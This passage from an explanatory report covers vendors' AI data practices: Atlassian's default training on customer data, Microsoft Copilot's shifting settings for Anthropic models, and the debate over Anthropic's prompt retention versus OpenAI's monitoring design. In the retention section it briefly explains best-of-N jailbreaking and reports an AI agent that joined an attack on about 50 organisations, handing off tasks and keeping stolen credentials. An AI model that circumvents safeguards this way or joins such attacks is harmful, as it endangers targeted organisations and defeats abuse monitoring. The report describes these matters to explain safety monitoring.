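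Whether the pump comment could reach another customer depends on the kind of model Atlassian trains. A model that writes text can sometimes reproduce unusual passages from its training data, while a model that ranks search results has no obvious way to repeat a sentence about pumps. In one of Atlassian's examples, Rovo learns that "ML" means machine learning at a software company and maximum load at a manufacturer. This is useful and harmless for a common acronym, but it would be a problem if Rovo learned the meaning of one company's secret project name the same way. There is no evidence that such a leak has happened.

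### What happens after an opt-out

If a customer opts out, or deletes an app or site, Atlassian promises to remove its data from the training datasets and to "retrain any models previously trained on that data". The promise to retrain is a strong one, because deleting the data alone would leave the trained models unchanged.

Suppose an Enterprise customer turns off both kinds of sharing on December 1, 2026. Atlassian's deadlines would be as follows.

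| Data | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In-app data in training datasets | December 31, 2026 |
| Scores, labels and numbers derived from the content | March 1, 2027 |
| Models trained on the data | None given |
| Phrases already extracted and no longer linked to the customer | Up to seven years' retention |

The promise is hard to enforce because it sets no deadline for retraining. If Atlassian waited for its next scheduled model, the old one could stay in use for months. Customers also can't see which models were trained on their data or whether Atlassian has replaced them.

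After a customer opts out, Atlassian stops looking for new patterns in the customer's old data but can keep the phrases it has already extracted. A phrase extracted in November 2026 could remain until late 2033. Atlassian's documents differ slightly on this point. In the FAQs, the company promises to remove "corresponding metadata" within 90 days, but in the detailed documentation it promises this only for the scores, labels and numbers.

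Arend, a customer on the forum, called seven years excessive. That length of time hardly matters for a common phrase like "vacation policy". The risk depends on how well the filter works, and Atlassian does not publish how many customers must use a phrase before it counts as common.

The settings that let a customer choose the country where its data is stored also don't apply to these phrases. Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* explains that the company applies those settings to contributed in-app data but cannot apply them to data it no longer associates with a particular customer.

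### Whether contributed data reaches OpenAI

Prompts reach outside model providers. Atlassian's subprocessor list effective May 15, 2026 names OpenAI, Google, Amazon's Bedrock service and a company called Typesafe AI as suppliers of generative features for every cloud product with Rovo enabled (Atlassian, 2026). Atlassian's *Rovo is designed for transparency*, in a version predating the August change, mentions the first three and Anthropic's models on Bedrock, but not Typesafe.

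In the forum thread *What data is sent to 3rd party providers when using Rovo?*, andre (2026) asked in February why the subprocessor list seemed to allow more sharing than the page about Rovo. An Atlassian employee replied on March 6 that the list was deliberately broad. The providers receive the prompt, relevant text from Jira or Confluence, and uploaded files, and under zero data retention agreements they store none of it. The employee added that customers' data "is not used to train models for other customers". That matched the terms at the time, but Atlassian began rolling out the new settings less than six weeks later.

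In a support article updated on August 13, 2026, Atlassian states that it never shares customer data, including metadata and in-app data, with outside AI providers "to train, fine-tune, or improve their AI models or services". So by Atlassian's account, contributed data does not train models belonging to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But Atlassian may use metadata to fine-tune (further train) open-source models on its own infrastructure. The article's title, "Rovo and Atlassian Intelligence customer data is not used for AI model training", is therefore misleading, because the text describes Atlassian training models on customer metadata.

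Atlassian's documents don't say which models it trains on in-app data, whether any of those models generate text, or whether it uses an outside model to prepare contributed data. For example, Atlassian plans to classify Jira tasks by intent, which OpenAI's models could do. Sending tasks to OpenAI for labelling would not break the promise in the support article, since OpenAI would not be using them to improve its own models.

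At least one other company may hold training data. Atlassian's subprocessor list includes Databricks, a data-processing company, as an infrastructure provider for "machine learning development, processing and training" in the United States. It is unclear from the list whether this includes contributed data. If it does, "Atlassian's infrastructure" includes another company's computers, as Slack's "trust boundary" did.

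### Who makes the choice

Only an organisation's administrators can see and change the settings. The engineer who wrote the comment about pumps cannot opt out individually, nor can Anna Keller or a member of the public who writes to a help desk run on Jira Service Management.

Atlassian's data processing agreement treats a customer's use of the products, "including relevant configurations and settings", as part of the customer's documented instructions to Atlassian. An administrator who never opens the settings page has therefore arguably instructed Atlassian to use the company's pages for training, at least on a Free or Standard plan.

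A schedule at the end of the agreement lets Atlassian use de-identified and aggregated customer data "to improve the Cloud Products and related Support and Advisory Services generally", subject to the contribution settings. The clause doesn't mention AI or training. Customers still own their data, and the main contract treats it as confidential. But the confidentiality clause lets Atlassian use the data to exercise its rights under the agreement, which include the right to use de-identified data, so a customer would probably struggle to argue that training breaches confidentiality.

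Atlassian's customer agreement, effective October 1, 2026, also makes the customer responsible for telling people about these uses and obtaining "all rights and consents necessary" (Atlassian, 2026). A small firm on the Free plan would therefore have to work out what its employees and clients need to know about Atlassian's model training. If it gets this wrong, the agreement's general cap on liability does not protect it. Atlassian's liability for free products is limited to $100, as far as the law allows.

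Atlassian can change the agreement by posting a new version, and must make reasonable efforts to post it 30 days ahead. For paying customers, changes normally wait until the next order or renewal. But Atlassian can apply a change sooner if it reflects new product features, and a customer who objects can only cancel and get a refund for the unused months.

### The arguments over default-on sharing

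Atlassian argues that "richer, more diverse customer data and usage patterns" will make its AI features better for everyone. This is plausible, since a firm with ten employees doesn't produce enough searches to train a good search model but can benefit from what Atlassian learns from thousands of others. Most customers never change a setting, so if sharing were off by default, Atlassian would learn mainly from the unusual few who turned it on. Slack had defended its own default in a similar way.

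But this argument supports collecting data from a broad mix of customers, which Atlassian's defaults don't do. By default, it collects in-app data mainly from Free and Standard customers, although large companies on Premium and Enterprise presumably have the most complicated projects to learn from. If pooling were as safe and beneficial as Atlassian suggests, it could have used the same default for everyone. The defaults more likely differ because large customers have lawyers and would have objected.

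Free customers arguably give Atlassian their data in exchange for the software, which is a familiar bargain. The exchange is harder to justify for Standard customers, who also pay, and for Premium customers, who still can't refuse metadata collection. Jason M_ called the policy one of several "incremental bait & switches", and the complaint has some merit for companies that moved years of work into Jira under the old rules. They can leave, but moving that work to another product would be slow and expensive.

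Broadcom, which sells a rival product called Rally and wants Atlassian's customers, argues that customers should not have to "quietly accept cross-customer contribution as the default price of innovation". It says that Rally's AI module cannot access a customer's data until the customer allows it, and that its language model does not train on customer data. Rally shows that a vendor can offer AI features for project management without pooling customer data by default.

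### Whether silence counts as consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Its recitals rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity, so an administrator's silence is not consent. Consent must also come from the person the data is about, which means that even an administrator who deliberately turned sharing on could not consent for Anna Keller.

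Under Atlassian's contract, the setting counts as an instruction from a controller to its processor, and Atlassian does not appear to rely on consent from these people. For example, a company can instruct its payroll provider to process salaries without asking each employee to agree, as long as the company has another legal basis.

Seibert Group, a software company, argues that training for all customers can't be a customer's instruction, because Atlassian trains for its own commercial ends and so acts as a controller. This seems largely right, since Atlassian chose the purpose and decides which features to build with the data. The idea of an instruction is especially strained for metadata, because a Premium customer can't give a different one. Atlassian could reply that processors often offer a standard service on fixed terms, and that customers instruct them by accepting those terms. But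 such terms usually describe work done for the customer, and Atlassian's data processing agreement itself separates improving the products "for Customer only" from improving them generally. The agreement says that Atlassian acts as a processor for the former but doesn't specify its role for the latter.

Atlassian's best defence is that de-identified data is no longer personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to training on it. That argument would work for a phrase like "vacation policy" that thousands of companies use. It is much less convincing for comments and pages with only the names removed, as with the night pharmacist. Atlassian also needs a legal basis for the de-identification itself, because that step processes the original text, names included.

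Legitimate interests is the obvious candidate for a legal basis under the GDPR. It allows a company to process data without consent if the company has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Improving software could qualify, and regulators have accepted this basis for some AI training. Health data is more difficult because the GDPR requires a further exception for it, which legitimate interests cannot supply, and Atlassian recognises in its agreement that customers may upload such data. In its FAQs, Atlassian answers a question about the GDPR by saying that the change does not affect how it supports customers' compliance, and names no legal basis.

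People whose data a company processes under legitimate interests also have a right to object. Under the agreement, if the pharmacist wrote to Atlassian, it would redirect her to the hospital. On a Free, Standard or Premium plan, the hospital could turn off in-app sharing for her ticket, but it would have no setting to turn off metadata sharing.

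## Microsoft 365 Copilot: adding Anthropic as a second model provider

Since September 2025, Microsoft has added, replaced and retired several settings that control whether Microsoft 365 Copilot sends data to Anthropic. Copilot customers have therefore had more to keep track of than Atlassian customers, whose choices are on one settings page. Anthropic's legal role also changed during this period, and for some models it later changed back.

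Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It can draw on a customer's files, emails and chats, so its prompts may include text written by people who don't use Copilot. It originally relied on OpenAI's models, but Microsoft ran them on its own cloud, Azure, so OpenAI did not receive the prompts. OpenAI was therefore not a subprocessor, as ChangePilot's *OpenAI as a Copilot subprocessor* explains. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the subprocessor list that Microsoft (2025) issued that February.

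### September 2025: an opt-in under Anthropic's terms

In September 2025, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to two parts of Copilot: Researcher, which writes reports from the web and a customer's own files, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants. Microsoft offered Claude first to customers who opted in through its early-access programme (Waters, 2025, *Integration Brings Anthropic Claude AI Models to Microsoft Copilot*).

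Customers who opted in accepted Anthropic's terms in place of Microsoft's data processing agreement and its promises about where data stays, how reliable the service is and who defends the customer against copyright claims. Microsoft's *Connect to AI models* warned that Anthropic would process the data "outside all Microsoft-managed environments and audit controls". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that Claude ran on Amazon's cloud.

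Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) objected most strongly to the loss of audit records. Microsoft's compliance tools normally record what people ask Copilot, which helps a company investigate a leak. The criticism was fair, but Microsoft had stated the drawbacks bluntly, and the terms applied to a customer only after an administrator had agreed to them.

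### January 2026: Anthropic becomes a subprocessor

On January 7, 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, and Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers. It left Claude off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Claude was not available in government clouds, according to Microsoft.

Microsoft calls a company in Anthropic's earlier position an "independent processor". Microsoft's *AI models overview* defines this as an outside AI provider that handles data under its own terms, without the protection of Microsoft's agreements. The term does not appear in the GDPR, under which Anthropic would probably be a processor in both its earlier and current positions. The practical difference between the two positions is whose contract the customer can rely on.

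In November 2025, if Anthropic had kept a prompt for longer than it promised, the customer would have had to pursue Anthropic under Anthropic's terms. From January 2026, the customer could hold Microsoft responsible instead under Article 28, and Microsoft's promise on copyright claims also covered Claude in Copilot. Microsoft also vets and monitors its subprocessors and forbids them to use the data for anything except the service it hired them to provide, according to its *Copilot subprocessor overview*.

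The new contract gave customers better legal protection, but their data still left Microsoft's computers, much as before. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in June 2026 that the data went from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States.

The new contract gave customers stronger rights against Microsoft, but it also made it easier for Microsoft to turn Claude on without asking them. Under the 2025 arrangement, someone at the customer organization had to accept Anthropic's terms. Once Anthropic was a subprocessor, the customer's existing agreement with Microsoft covered it, so Microsoft only had to give notice and could treat silence as acceptance.

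Microsoft's documents give several dates for this change, most of which refer to different steps. The new switch appeared on December 8, 2025, already on for most customers, and took effect on January 7, 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) also dates Microsoft's notice to December 8, so administrators had 30 days to refuse. Microsoft first expected to finish adding Claude to Researcher by the end of January, but wrote on February 2 that it needed more time for testing, according to Microsoft's *Coming Soon*. An update of March 3, which Cloudscout's *Coming Soon* reproduces, moved the date to the end of March.

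Microsoft gives two dates for the end of the old opt-in. In its early documentation, it wrote that it had deprecated the setting on January 7, but on a later page it wrote that it "decommissioned" it on May 1, 2026. Most likely Microsoft replaced the old opt-in in January and cut off its remaining users in May. European customers who had accepted Anthropic's terms in 2025 then lost Claude unless they opted in again, because their old choice did not carry over to the new switch.

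### What the EU Data Boundary promises

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process customer data for Microsoft 365 and other online services within the EU and EFTA. It is part of the contract for eligible customers and costs nothing extra. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, describes the commitment as going beyond what regulation requires.

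The UK is outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, but Microsoft separately commits to processing Copilot data within certain countries. This option became available in the UK by the end of 2025, according to Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026). When Anthropic became a subprocessor, Microsoft excluded Claude from both commitments. A German company that turned Claude on could therefore have its files stored in Europe while Claude processed passages from them in the United States.

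This would not by itself breach the GDPR, because the regulation does not require personal data to stay in Europe. It allows a transfer if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, or under safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved. A company relying on those clauses must check that the destination country's law does not undermine them. joselugo-website.pages.dev's *Claude, Anthropic, and the Microsoft Contract* names these clauses as the safeguard for US processing under Anthropic's own business terms. Microsoft (2025) stated in an FAQ about the boundary that its online services already complied with EU rules.

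Because of the exclusion, the German company must still tell the people concerned that their data goes outside the EU and which safeguard covers the transfer. If it has promised its own clients that their data would stay in Europe, turning on Claude could break that contract without breaking the GDPR. Processing inside the boundary can also be unlawful, for example if a company has no legal basis for analysing its employees' private messages.

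### Spring 2026: a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint

In spring 2026, Microsoft gave customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK a second setting, which allows Claude only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Administrators can change it only while the main Anthropic setting is off for all users. The second setting therefore mattered only to customers who had not accepted Claude more generally, and Microsoft turned it on for some of them.

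According to Microsoft's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, the change would take effect on May 4, 2026, and data would be processed outside the EU Data Boundary. Cloudscout's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) dates this notice to April 3. But Microsoft's documentation says the setting is on by default for accounts created after March 25, 2026, and tells customers with older accounts to check their notices.

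These dates probably apply to different customers. The setting was on from the start for new accounts, and it was turned on May 4 for older accounts that received the April notice. The documentation does not specify which older accounts were affected, so an administrator could find out only by checking the notice or the setting.

The notices about Word were also confusing. On April 30, Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude would be available for editing Word documents by late May, off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. The April 3 notice, however, had Word in its title, with support to follow in summer. The April 30 notice probably concerned the main setting. If so, a European customer could have had no Claude in Word in May, then received it in summer through the second setting. Anyone who had read only the April 30 notice could reasonably have thought there was nothing to do.

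The company Everywan argued on its blog that Microsoft kept Claude off in Europe because Claude was excluded from the boundary. This is a plausible explanation for the January default, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft turned Claude on for some European customers in May, when the exclusion still applied.

### June 2026: models whose data Anthropic keeps

In June 2026, Microsoft began offering Claude Fable 5 in Copilot Cowork, a feature that carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and other apps. Anthropic stores this model's prompts and outputs for safety purposes, so Microsoft put it on separate terms. According to a June copy of Microsoft's documentation, Anthropic is an independent processor for such models and a subprocessor for the other Claude models in Copilot.

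The contract that covers a prompt therefore depends on the model. If an administrator has enabled both types and an employee switches from an ordinary Claude model to Fable 5, the next prompt falls under Anthropic's data processing agreement instead of Microsoft's. The employee sees a message that "your prompts and responses are retained by the model provider", according to Microsoft's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*. The message is clear about retention but omits the change of contract.

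Microsoft kept these models off by default everywhere and let administrators restrict them to chosen users. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft also limited its own staff's use of Fable 5.

Microsoft first labeled these Anthropic models "Preview models with Data Retention". The label was confusing because, as Microsoft's *Manage preview AI models* explains, "preview" describes how finished a model is, not how it handles data. Microsoft hosts some preview models itself, and data sent to those stays inside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft has since changed the label to "Anthropic models with Data Retention". Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) quotes the current page, which still lists these models as "off by default for all scenarios" and outside the customer's agreement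 with Microsoft.

### July to December 2026: more defaults

In July, Copilot gained a separate administrator setting for OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would enable OpenAI as a subprocessor on July 24 unless an administrator acted first, which would let OpenAI run some of Copilot's models on its own infrastructure. Choosing "No users" blocks only those models. If a customer refuses OpenAI as a subprocessor, Copilot still uses the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure.

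On November 5, Lamanna announced that Claude's processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026, and described the Anthropic setting as disabled by default in those regions. Nine days later, Topedia Blog reported that Microsoft would turn Claude on for these customers on December 9 unless an administrator had refused.

UK customers will get the same default on the same day, but Anthropic will process their data in the United States, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a report by The Register. Microsoft can argue that the new default comes with a solution to the location problem for EU customers, but it can't make that argument for UK customers.

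Microsoft plans to turn Claude on for EU customers on December 9, but Lamanna promised only that processing would be inside the boundary by the end of the year. Until then, Claude could process EU customers' data outside the boundary. A customer that needs its data to stay in Europe should confirm that processing has moved inside the boundary before relying on it.

The table shows how the arrangement has changed. The last row describes Microsoft's plan as of December 5, 2026.

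| Stage | Whose contract applies | Default | Who can change it | Where the data goes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, first opt-in | Anthropic's | Off | An administrator | Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud | Claude as an option in Researcher |
| January 7, 2026, main setting | Microsoft's | On in most regions; off in the EU, EFTA and UK | Global administrator or AI Administrator | Mainly the US, outside the EU Data Boundary | A label when Claude is in use; "Try Claude" in Researcher and Excel |
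| Spring 2026, Word, Excel and PowerPoint setting | Microsoft's | On for newer accounts in the EU, EFTA and UK, and for some older ones | AI Administrator | Outside the EU Data Boundary | Claude as an option for editing; Copilot may also use it by default |
| June 2026, models with data retention | Anthropic's | Off everywhere | An administrator | Anthropic stores it, possibly outside the customer's region | A message that the model provider keeps prompts and responses |
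| December 9, 2026, new European default | Microsoft's | On in the EU, EFTA and UK unless refused | AI Administrator | Inside the boundary for the EU and EFTA; the US for the UK | Claude available throughout Copilot |

The second row lists two roles because the sources differ. According to Microsoft's early-2026 page, changing the setting required a global administrator, who controls the customer's whole account. Topedia Blog wrote in January that someone with the narrower AI Administrator role could also change it, and Microsoft's later page on the Office apps names that role. To find out who could have turned Claude on, a customer would need to check both groups.

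### An administrator who refused in January

Suppose Marta runs Microsoft 365 for a Dutch engineering firm that has had its account since 2019. In January 2026 she decides against Claude, because the firm has promised two clients that their drawings and emails will stay in the EU. She opens the admin centre, sees that the Anthropic setting is off and leaves it that way.

By June she needs to check her settings again, starting with the one for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. This setting can take effect because the main one is off, and her January decision doesn't cover it. If Microsoft turned it on in May, an employee who asks Copilot to rework a client's spreadsheet may have been sending figures to Anthropic outside the boundary. She can't tell from the documentation whether her older account was affected, so she has to check the setting itself.

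Marta should then check that nobody has enabled the models with data retention for a trial group. Microsoft leaves them off by default, but another administrator may have turned them on, and the firm's agreement with Microsoft would not cover that use. If a colleague opted in to Claude in 2025, that permission ended by May 1 at the latest. The firm should still record the opt-in, because Anthropic's terms covered any data sent at the time. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU* advises customers to document their decision for audits, and it would help Marta to note the date and which settings she checked.

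Even if everything is off in June, Marta should choose "No users" and save the setting before December 9. Microsoft will respect an explicit refusal, but it will turn Claude on for all users where nobody has made a selection. Marta looked at the switch in January and left it alone, which may count as no selection.

Marta would be worse off if she had missed the change in May. Microsoft is retiring the option that allows Claude only in the Office apps, and customers on it will move to "All users" unless they pick another setting, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). If the May default had put her firm on that option, this second default could extend Claude to the rest of Copilot, taking the firm from no Claude to Claude for all users without anyone there choosing it. If she had actively refused the main setting in January, that might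 prevent the change, but Microsoft's published rules don't clearly cover an account with both a refusal and the apps-only option.

### How well Microsoft told its customers

Microsoft told administrators much more in advance than Zoom, Dropbox or Slack had told their customers. In its February 2025 list, it promised to disclose new subprocessors before using them and to notify Microsoft 365 administrators in the UK and the European Economic Area automatically. It then gave about a month's notice of the January, May and December changes. It named Anthropic each time, and stated prominently that Claude was outside the EU Data Boundary, the fact most likely to deter European customers.

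The notices were less clear about what would happen to a customer who did nothing. Microsoft introduced the Word, Excel and PowerPoint setting as a way to "provide more flexibility on model choice". Customers could already choose Claude through the main setting, so the new setting mostly added a default that sent data outside the boundary. Lamanna's November post was accurate about the default when published, but a European administrator who relied on it alone would have missed the December 9 deadline.

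Microsoft's notices are also hard to check later. Microsoft revises its documentation pages in place. Copies from October 2025, early 2026 and June 2026 describe three different arrangements. Many notices appear in an admin centre that ordinary employees cannot open, so outsiders depend on bloggers and consultancies that republish them.

The individual switches are reasonable, since a company might well accept Claude in Excel but not in Outlook. But turning them off doesn't affect any switches added later. Microsoft could fix this by adding an option to keep every outside model provider off, including future ones, until an administrator turns that provider on.

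Employees get less information than administrators. Microsoft says that Copilot shows when Claude is in use, which is more than many products do. But a label that appears while Claude is already working is too late for anyone who would have objected. Researcher can use one company's model to write a report and another's to review it, so a single request can involve two providers.

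## Retention that overrides the vendor's promise: Anthropic's 30-day rule and the court order against OpenAI

Copilot's message that the model provider keeps prompts reflects a rule that Anthropic applies to its strongest models everywhere, so it affects any vendor that builds a feature on one of them. A vendor can set its own deletion schedule, but it cannot delete a copy that its model provider has chosen to keep or that a court has ordered the provider to keep. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would normally have deleted, and in June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its new models.

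### What zero data retention leaves out

Vendors that want to promise quick deletion usually ask their model provider for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this only to businesses they approve. In these terms, the "customer" is whoever buys the model from them, which for an AI feature is the vendor.

Anthropic can still store some data under a zero data retention agreement. It can store inputs and outputs "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse", and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers regardless. Some functions also store data despite the agreement. If a vendor uploads a contract through Anthropic's file-storage function so that users can ask about it all week, Anthropic keeps the contract until the vendor deletes it. The vendor could then truthfully tell a law firm that it has a zero data retention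 agreement while the firm's contract is still on Anthropic's servers.

Similarly, 15 of the 28 API functions OpenAI lists are not eligible for zero data retention and may keep data even when a vendor has turned it on. Some eligible functions also hold data briefly. For example, spoken answers are kept for an hour, and a cache of partly processed prompts can last up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, that tool's operator applies its own retention policy.

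OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for particular businesses, after notifying them in writing. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that people normally don't review. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The notice goes to the vendor, so a law firm that uses the vendor's product will hear about it only if the vendor passes it on.

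### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began keeping all prompts and answers for both. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as hacking and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule. It added the 5.1 versions on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9. Anthropic keeps the data for at least 30 days by default, on its own platform and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It can keep the data longer if the law requires it or a safety investigation is under way.

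Most businesses would not have noticed the rule, since Anthropic already kept their prompts for up to 30 days. It affected those with zero data retention, including companies in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare, and vendors that had promised such companies that no AI provider would store their text.

A vendor with zero data retention could not come under the rule entirely by accident, because it had to turn on retention before it could use Fable 5. Amazon blocked requests from accounts that had not done so. But Anthropic does not offer zero data retention in any workspace (a separate area of a business's account) where someone can access a covered model, so a vendor that turned on Fable 5 for one feature would need a second workspace to keep zero data retention for its other features.

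Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. A filter that keeps no record of past requests cannot count the attempts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays a subtler example from Axios, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security consultant might ask any of these questions innocently, so a single question is little evidence of misuse.

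There is some evidence that attackers work this way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent took part in an operation against roughly 50 organisations, handing attack tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic is the source for this case and has an interest in the conclusion, but the general point is hard to dispute, and banks look for fraud across many transactions for the same reason.

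Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic ruled out using the stored text to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety. This appears to allow Anthropic to use the text to improve the safety classifiers.

Anthropic's description of human review has become looser since June. The original version of its policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, let employees see a conversation only if it had been "flagged for potential serious harm" or the business had asked in writing. Reviewers had to use tools that prevented exporting, copying or downloading. The current version lists a flag for "potential harm" as one example of a reason for access and no longer mentions the restrictions on the tools. The exception to deletion used to cover data that was "part of a safety investigation" and now covers data that Anthropic's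 automated systems have flagged, although the company's list of covered models still uses the narrower wording.

Anthropic's practice may not have changed, and under both versions it limits access to approved reviewers and logs that access. But a vendor that copied the June wording into its own privacy page would now be promising its customers more than Anthropic promises the vendor.

### Whether the data left Amazon's cloud

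The rule caused the most confusion on Amazon's Bedrock service. With every earlier model on Bedrock, prompts stayed inside Amazon's cloud and never reached the model's developer, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Many companies used Bedrock partly for this reason.

To use Fable 5 through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, customers had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share". According to its documentation, AWS treated this as an instruction to keep the data and share it with the model provider. Security analysts at Securosis quoted AWS's warning that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary" and complained that AWS's Bedrock service had turned from a neutral broker into a "passthrough". They attributed the requirement to Anthropic rather than Amazon.

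But Anthropic wrote in its June policy that data retained through Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment". A vendor relying on Anthropic's policy would have told its customers that their text stayed with Amazon, while one relying on AWS's notice would have had to add Anthropic to its subprocessor list.

AWS has since replaced "provider_data_share", which it now describes as a legacy setting, with "aws_review", under which Amazon's staff do any human review. It states that content does not leave AWS under either setting, and that review by the model provider "is not supported today". It is unclear whether Anthropic received any prompts from Bedrock before the change.

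According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, but for most OpenAI models on Bedrock it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Keeping only flagged requests is much less intrusive and would catch an attacker who eventually asks for something obviously harmful, but it would miss one whose requests all look harmless on their own, which is the case Anthropic is worried about.

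### The objections

Anthropic predicted in a risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Microsoft limited its own staff's use of Fable 5 because of the policy, PYMNTS reported, even as it offered the model to Copilot customers.

Forrester, a research firm, pointed out that using one of these models voided a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. A business could avoid this by staying on older Claude models, whose terms did not change. That was reasonable in June, but the drawbacks grow with each release because Anthropic can apply the same rule to every later model of similar capability.

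Some of the objections were about the extra work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a business that lets Anthropic store its data may have to tell all of its own customers and update their contracts. Other objections were about who might read the text. Many companies have rules about who can see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and those rules are unlikely to allow access for Anthropic's reviewers. A law firm could not simply decide to give them access, even if they were perfectly discreet.

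### Safety checks without the provider keeping the text

On August 19, OpenAI previewed another approach, Private Safety Processing. The announcement was partly aimed at Anthropic, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it that way. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but the two companies disagreed about who should hold the text.

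OpenAI began rolling out the system on September 22, according to the consultancy Convective. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* describes how it works, based on OpenAI's guide for developers:

1. A safety classifier picks out an interaction, or the system selects it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the business's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The business must not delete them sooner.
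3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where each record is, but no copy of the text.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related records. If they find one, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but none of the content.
5. The business receives the full alert and can investigate. It can choose to show OpenAI the text, for instance to appeal against a penalty.

If the business also manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the records. OpenAI said in August that it was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the business holds.

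The records still exist, so "zero data retention" means only that OpenAI doesn't keep them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made this point to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He argued that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something, and that the burden of investigating has moved to the business. He thought the design was feasible but hard to verify. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that technical guarantees about how data is accessed could help with both safety and privacy.

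A vendor that has promised to delete all customer text within seven days can't keep that promise for any record the system selects, even though the record is in the vendor's own storage.

### How Anthropic revised its rule

The Stack reported that the day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 businesses on a similar system. Anthropic announced it in early September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A business can store the monitored data in its own cloud account, encrypt it with its own keys and choose fully automated review. Each is optional. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the business pays its cloud company for storage.

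Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If they find any, they produce what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, and the business's security team can collect it from the company's storage or feed it into its existing security software. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations, and nobody uses them to train models or classifiers.

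Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible businesses ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, but it was only a temporary one, because Anthropic's long-term plan was to move the data rather than stop keeping it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the June policy would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers, and that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

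Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. By November 25 the beta worked on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry, which gives developers access to Claude on Azure. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safety checks and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic says neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage, which implies one of them holds the data briefly beforehand.

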